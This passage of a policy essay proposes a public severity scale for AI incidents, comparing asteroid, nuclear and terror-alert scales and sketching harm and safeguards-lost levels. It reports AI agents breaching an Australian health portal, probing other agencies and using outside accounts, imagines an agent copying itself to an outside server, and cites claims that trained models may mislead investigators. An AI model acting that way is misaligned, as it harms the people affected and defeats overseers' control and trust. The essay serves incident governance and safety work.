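OpenAI also revised smaller points. On 28 July it added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a reporting failure if each correction is dated, so that readers can see what the companies knew at the time. OpenAI dated its updates, so a rater could reconstruct the provisional ratings in the table.

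For the Medicare breach, the delay mattered more than any revision because the public could not have rated the incident for 14 weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about OpenAI's delay and ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had noticed nothing. In September, Marles had described the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data there. The attempt failed, so the harm rating stays at Negligible, but attempts on two agencies are harder to dismiss as one odd decision.

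The government has a fuller account, but outsiders can't use it to check these ratings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government published and accepted 18 recommendations from its review but withheld the findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Such a rule would cover the Medicare breach even at a harm rating of Negligible. The government also plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

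## How a public scale for AI incidents could be built

Designers of a public scale for AI incidents have several working and failed models to learn from:

| Scale | What it rates | Inputs | Who rates | What changes a rating | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino | Possible asteroid impacts | Impact probability and energy | Three monitoring teams, by formula | New observations | Leaves out the date |
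| Palermo | The same, against the background risk | As Torino, plus date and base rate | The same teams | New observations | Hard to read; uncertain base rate |
| INES | Nuclear accidents and safety failures | Releases, doses, damage, safety layers | The country where it happened | Better facts | Stops at 7; countries rate themselves |
| Doomsday Clock | Danger to humanity | Expert discussion | The Bulletin's board | Yearly review | No anchors |
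| US terror colours, 2002–2011 | Threat of attack | Secret intelligence | US government | New threat reports | No system for coming down |
| MIT tracker | Harm from AI incidents | Public reports | A language model | New reports or a new model | Misses near misses |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Flaws in AI safeguards | Capability gain, scope, ease of use and discovery | Mainly developers | Better tools elsewhere | Moving baseline |

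The Doomsday Clock, INES and the Torino scale have each lasted more than 25 years. Each has a permanent organisation behind it, a number short enough for a headline and a known occasion for changing that number. The terror alert had no dedicated staff and lasted nine years. Lasting a long time doesn't make a scale accurate. The Clock is the oldest of the three, but nobody can work out its setting from data, as an outsider can with a Torino or INES level.

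The scales also differ in how much their raters can measure. Wheatley and colleagues liken INES to the Mercalli scale, which rates earthquakes by their effects, from I (not felt) to XII (total destruction). Seismologists gradually replaced it with the Richter scale once they had instruments to record ground motion. No instrument records the strength of an AI incident, so an AI scale would have to resemble Mercalli's more closely and use effects that people can count.

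### One scale or two

A single scale for both past events and future dangers would be easier to publicise. But it would force raters to compare actual deaths with catastrophes that may never happen, and a change in the rating could reflect either new facts about past events or a new forecast.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. Near misses would therefore count, as precursors already do in American rules for nuclear power and dangerous biological research. But the public could not apply this test without seeing the document, and a developer that made vaguer claims might have fewer incidents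 to report.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive as a contested question. With two scales, governments could start rating events before that question is settled. The event scale should come first because its raters would have actual events to investigate.

### Harm alone, or safeguards too

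A scale based only on realised harm is the easiest to check, but it puts most near misses at the bottom. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) describes an alternative from workplace safety that rates every incident twice from 0 to 5, once for the injury that occurred and once for the worst injury that could have occurred. Level 4 is one death and level 5 is several. If a hammer falls from scaffolding and lands beside a worker, the actual level is 0 and the potential level is probably 4. Safety managers can use the potential level to estimate how serious the next accident might be.

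Rating incidents by their potential harm works badly for AI because the worst case has no obvious limit. A falling hammer can kill one or two people, but a rater could imagine almost any escaped AI agent causing a catastrophe. Investigators can more reliably establish which safeguards failed and what was left to stop the system, much as nuclear regulators do when they rate defence in depth. Potential harm would still be useful as an upper limit on the rating, so that a total loss of safeguards around a harmless system doesn't get a high one.

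Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility and spread across borders as separate criteria for escalation. Both matter to a government deciding how to respond, but including them in the severity level would count some harm twice, since an incident that spreads usually harms more people and every death is irreversible. A rater could instead attach labels such as "irreversible" or "several countries" without changing the level.

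Gomez and colleagues also want ratings to reflect who was harmed, because a sexual deepfake of a child is legally different from one of an adult. A label would work here too, and raters wouldn't have to decide how many times worse the harm to a child is.

### How many levels, and how far apart

*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) discusses the US military's safety standard, which sorts accidents into severity categories and frequency levels. The paper argues that such categories should be spaced logarithmically, because that matches the limits of what people can intuitively tell apart.

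The right spacing also depends on how well raters know the facts. Suppose a scale covers losses from $100,000 to $100 billion, a millionfold range, and investigators can estimate each loss to within a factor of two either way. If losses are spread evenly across the logarithmic range, this is how often an estimate will cross a boundary between levels:

| Steps across the range | Size of each step | Estimates that cross a boundary |
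|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100-fold | 30% |
| 6 | 10-fold | 60% |
| 12 | About 3-fold | All |

The 100-fold steps give the most stable ratings, but they assign the same rating to a loss of $20 million and one of $900 million. Tenfold steps separate those two, but many incidents could then reasonably get either of two adjacent ratings. Tenfold steps are probably the better choice if raters publish a range, such as "3, possibly 4".

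### Disputed causes

Raters who wait for a court to decide whether AI caused a death may wait for years, but if they accept every allegation, they will record harm that AI didn't cause. Some incidents also have no single cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. It gives the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination.

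An AI system's own account of an incident may not help investigators. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Eurasia Review recommends relying on tool logs, network records and accounts from the people affected.

The simplest solution is to rate the harm and state separately whether AI's contribution is confirmed, probable, disputed or ruled out. One taxonomy that the AI Incident Database hosts already marks technical causes as "known" or "potential", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Adam Raine's death would get a harm level and the label "AI contribution disputed". Newspapers might drop the label, which would be unfair to a company that turned out not to be responsible. Leaving disputed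 cases out of annual totals would limit the damage but wouldn't prevent unfair headlines.

### Provisional ratings and a public log

Early ratings can mislead, as Fukushima's did. But *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that an incident has to be escalated early enough for other countries to help contain it. A provisional rating should therefore give a range, a level of confidence and the date of the evidence.

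Raters should give no figure when the plausible range exceeds a factor of 100, as in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. On a scale where each level is ten times the one below, a range that wide would usually touch three levels, and "not yet rated" would be a better answer than the middle level.

A public log would keep every earlier rating and record whether each change came from new facts, a corrected mistake or new rules. Otherwise readers could think a year was more dangerous when only the rules had changed. The terror alert tended to stay at the same level. To avoid this, provisional ratings could also expire after, say, 90 days unless the raters confirmed them.

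### Anchors that stay fixed as models improve

Deaths and injuries are good anchors for the scale because they mean the same thing whichever AI model is involved. Dollar thresholds need a base year because 3% inflation would halve their real value in about 23 years.

Technical terms go out of date much faster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that a taxonomy based on the methods used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Matias and Zhang similarly complain that laws defining dangerous models by the computing power used to train them can miss small models acting as agents. The anchors for lost safeguards should describe whether anyone could still stop the system, and leave out how advanced it was.

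A public scale would need a fixed baseline, unlike the Jailbreak Rating Framework's moving one, because people must be able to compare incidents across decades. When the rules need changing, raters could apply the old and new versions to the same set of past incidents and publish both results.

### An illustrative scale from 0 to 7

The scale below is only an illustration of how these choices might fit together. No organisation has adopted or tested it. It has two criteria, harm done and safeguards lost, and these are the anchors for harm:

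| Level | Deaths | Serious injuries | Other people harmed | Financial loss, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Fewer than 10 | Under $100,000 |
| 1 | None | None | 10–99 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 2 | None | 1–9 | 100–999 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 1–9 | 10–99 | 1,000–9,999 | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 10–99 | 100–999 | 10,000–99,999 | $100 million to $1 billion |
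| 5 | 100–999 | 1,000–9,999 | 100,000–999,999 | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| 6 | 1,000–9,999 | 10,000–99,999 | 1 million to 10 million | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| 7 | 10,000 or more | 100,000 or more | More than 10 million | More than $100 billion |

"Other people harmed" covers documented psychological harm, violations of rights and exposure of intimate data. Being hospitalized or wrongly imprisoned counts as a serious injury.

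Unlike the MIT levels, this scale can combine several moderate harms from one incident, because each column implies a sum of money:

T = financial loss + $10 million × deaths + $1 million × serious injuries + $10,000 × other people harmed

Harm level = log₁₀(T / $10,000), rounded down, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 7

For example, an accident with 3 deaths, 40 serious injuries and $50 million in losses would be at level 3 in each column. The total is $30 million + $40 million + $50 million = $120 million, which gives 4.08, or level 4.

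The weights are close to those in a British government scale. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the UK's National Protective Security Authority defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in losses. This implies that one death is equivalent to very roughly £10 million in losses or ten casualties. Other weights are defensible and would change some ratings. For example, doubling the value of a death would raise the level of about 30% of the incidents in which deaths made up nearly all the harm. The $10,000 figure for other harm has the least support. Gomez and colleagues warn that all such comparisons involve value judgements and tend to favour harms that are easy to count.

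Specialists could use the unrounded, uncapped value, as astronomers use Palermo values. A disaster as deadly as Covid-19, which killed more than 7 million people, would score 9.8 based on deaths alone.

The second criterion stops at 5:

| Level | Safeguards lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | Every safeguard worked |
| 1 | One failed, but at least two others could still have stopped the system |
| 2 | Only one working safeguard was left |
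| 3 | None of the operator's safeguards stopped the system, and the event ended by chance, through an outsider or because the system stopped |
| 4 | The operator knew what was happening but needed more than 24 hours to stop it |
| 5 | Nobody can stop the system or recover what escaped, such as the weights of a dangerous model |

Raters would add one level, up to the maximum of 5, if the operator had ignored earlier warnings. The safeguards level could not exceed the harm level of the worst outcome that the system's access made possible. The headline rating would be the higher of the harm and safeguards levels, with both printed beside it.

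Under these rules, the Hugging Face attack would have a harm level of 1 or 2 and a safeguards level of 3. The safeguards level would rise to 4 once investigators revealed the missed warnings.

One objection is that an event that hurt nobody could get a 5, one level above an accident that killed 50 people. INES prevents this by capping near accidents at 3. The higher cap makes sense for AI only because a system that nobody can stop, or a stolen model, could still do great harm soon afterward. Someone who disagrees could lower the cap to 3 without changing the rest of the scale.

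### Whether a Torino-type scale for AI is possible

A hazard scale like the Torino scale needs a probability that observers can update. Observers also need a background frequency to judge whether that probability is unusual.

Engineers have long estimated the chance of accidents with few or no precedents. Nuclear engineers, for instance, break a core meltdown into a sequence of failures and estimate how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. Assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm in society, write down the evidence and assumptions for each step, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands. Where there are few past cases, each band spans about a factor of ten, because anything more precise would be guesswork.

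Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, consider cybersecurity a promising field for such estimates. Attacks were common before AI, so there is a baseline, and existing reporting systems pick up many of them. Minor harms should also appear before major ones, because attackers will break into weak systems before well-defended ones.

In a Palermo-type calculation with invented numbers, forecasters might see a 2% chance that an AI-run attack will cause more than $10 billion in damage within a year, while attacks that costly have happened once every 20 years from all causes. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, and its logarithm is −0.4. If forecasters raised the probability to 10% after a run of smaller attacks, as astronomers update probabilities after new observations, the value would rise to +0.3.

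The method does not work for a loss of control over an advanced AI system. Four years of chatbots without a global catastrophe show only that the yearly rate of such catastrophes is probably below 0.75. With the same 2% forecast, the Palermo-type value could therefore be anything above −1.6. Wars and pandemics have killed millions of people, so forecasters could instead take the background frequency from disasters of all causes, but they would still need the probability of the AI event.

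The probability is harder to estimate. If a scenario has four steps and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 81 if all the errors point the same way. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about a factor of nine. Caputo and colleagues add that the severity of losing control is difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

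Laboratory tests can't fill the gap yet. Caputo and colleagues describe capability tests as lower bounds on what a model can do, and the tests don't measure how skilled its users are or how well their targets defend themselves. Models also change with retraining and new releases. An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on its rating, but a developer might respond to a high rating by fixing the problem, which would make even a correct forecast look wrong.

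A hazard scale therefore looks possible for cyberattacks and perhaps for fraud, with forecasts covering a year or two that people could then check. For dangers that nobody can quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would be the complete scenario, and the lower tiers would be partial versions of it. For loss of control, a lower tier might be an agent that copies itself to an outside server and stays there for a day. The public could learn from such tiers what to watch for, without the scale implying a probability that nobody knows.

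### Who should do the rating

Caputo and colleagues call the choice of who sets risk levels an important political question that governments have so far left to AI companies. There are four main candidates:

| Rater | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They have the records and can act first | They benefit from low ratings |
| A government institute | It can test models and handle secrets | The government may be embarrassed by the result |
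| An international body | It can apply the same rules everywhere | Countries must agree on the rules and share evidence |
| An independent panel | It has no product or policy to defend | It has no access to evidence unless the law provides it |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It finds that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad.

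Aviation separates incident reporting and accident investigation from regulation. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep staff names confidential. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, and it lets outside experts take part. Wei and Heim think this independence has made companies more willing to cooperate.

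Independent projects without official support have not worked as well. Wei and Heim credit the AI Incident Database and similar projects with making AI's risks more visible, but say these projects lack support from industry and government and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. A rating panel would need legal access to evidence. Under Ortega's proposal, developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could examine the model and its documentation.

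An independent national panel with those powers seems the best choice for an AI event scale. Developers would supply the facts and could publish their own rating, but the panel's would be official. An international body could maintain the rules and train raters, much as the IAEA does for INES, without rating every incident itself. This would still take some negotiation, because The Future Society lists international harmonisation among the difficulties. The panel should also be separate from any office that issues fines. New York's RAISE Act makes one office responsible for both monitoring incidents and enforcing the law, and Matias and Zhang warn that the Act gives some companies a reason not to report. They recommend making reporting less burdensome and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

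Two people should rate each incident separately, with a third to settle any difference of more than one level. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) illustrates the problem with relying on one rater. Its single human reviewer first labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the answer that several language models had agreed on, and disagreed with that answer about 75% of the time. The reviewer finally overrode the models on 553 incidents (46%), apparently having switched to their answer in about 350 cases. Without a second reviewer, nobody can tell which of these changes were improvements. The labels were for types of incident rather than severity, but relying on a single severity rater would leave the same doubt.

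The panel would also need reports from many sources. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. AI companies' automatic monitoring also misses some incidents that people report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

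### Tests before launch

#### Agreement between raters

Raters who had no part in writing the rules should score the same incidents separately. The MIT scale's test used ten incidents, which is too few to measure agreement precisely. If two raters give the same level in 7 cases out of 10, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%.

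The designers should set a minimum level of agreement between raters in advance and apply it to each criterion separately. Raters will probably agree more about deaths than about whether a safeguard was still working. If the harm criterion met the minimum and the safeguard criterion did not, the panel could publish harm levels while it rewrote the safeguard anchors.

#### Back-testing on past incidents

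Gomez and colleagues tested their procedure on incidents they had chosen themselves. In a stricter test, someone else would choose the incidents, including minor ones, near misses and cases in which AI turned out to be irrelevant. Raters would get only the documents available after one day, then one week, then three months. If they gave ranges with 90% confidence, about 90% of those ranges should contain the final level. Obscure incidents would work best because raters would be less likely to know the outcome already.

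No AI incident has clearly reached the top levels, so testers would need substitutes. One is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and, according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues, erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. The crash would be level 7 on the illustrative scale if paper losses count. Most prices recovered the same day, so the rules would have to specify that only lasting losses count.

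#### Public comprehension

There is little evidence about how well the public understands even the established scales. NASA's review of the 2024 YR4 episode, for instance, didn't survey the public. Researchers could test an AI scale by showing randomly chosen groups the same incident as a bare number, as a number with a sentence of explanation, or as separate levels for harm and safeguards. They would then ask how many people had been hurt, whether the danger was over, and how much worse a 5 is than a 4. A version would fail if many readers thought that a 4 for lost safeguards meant people had died, or that a 5 was only slightly worse than a 4.
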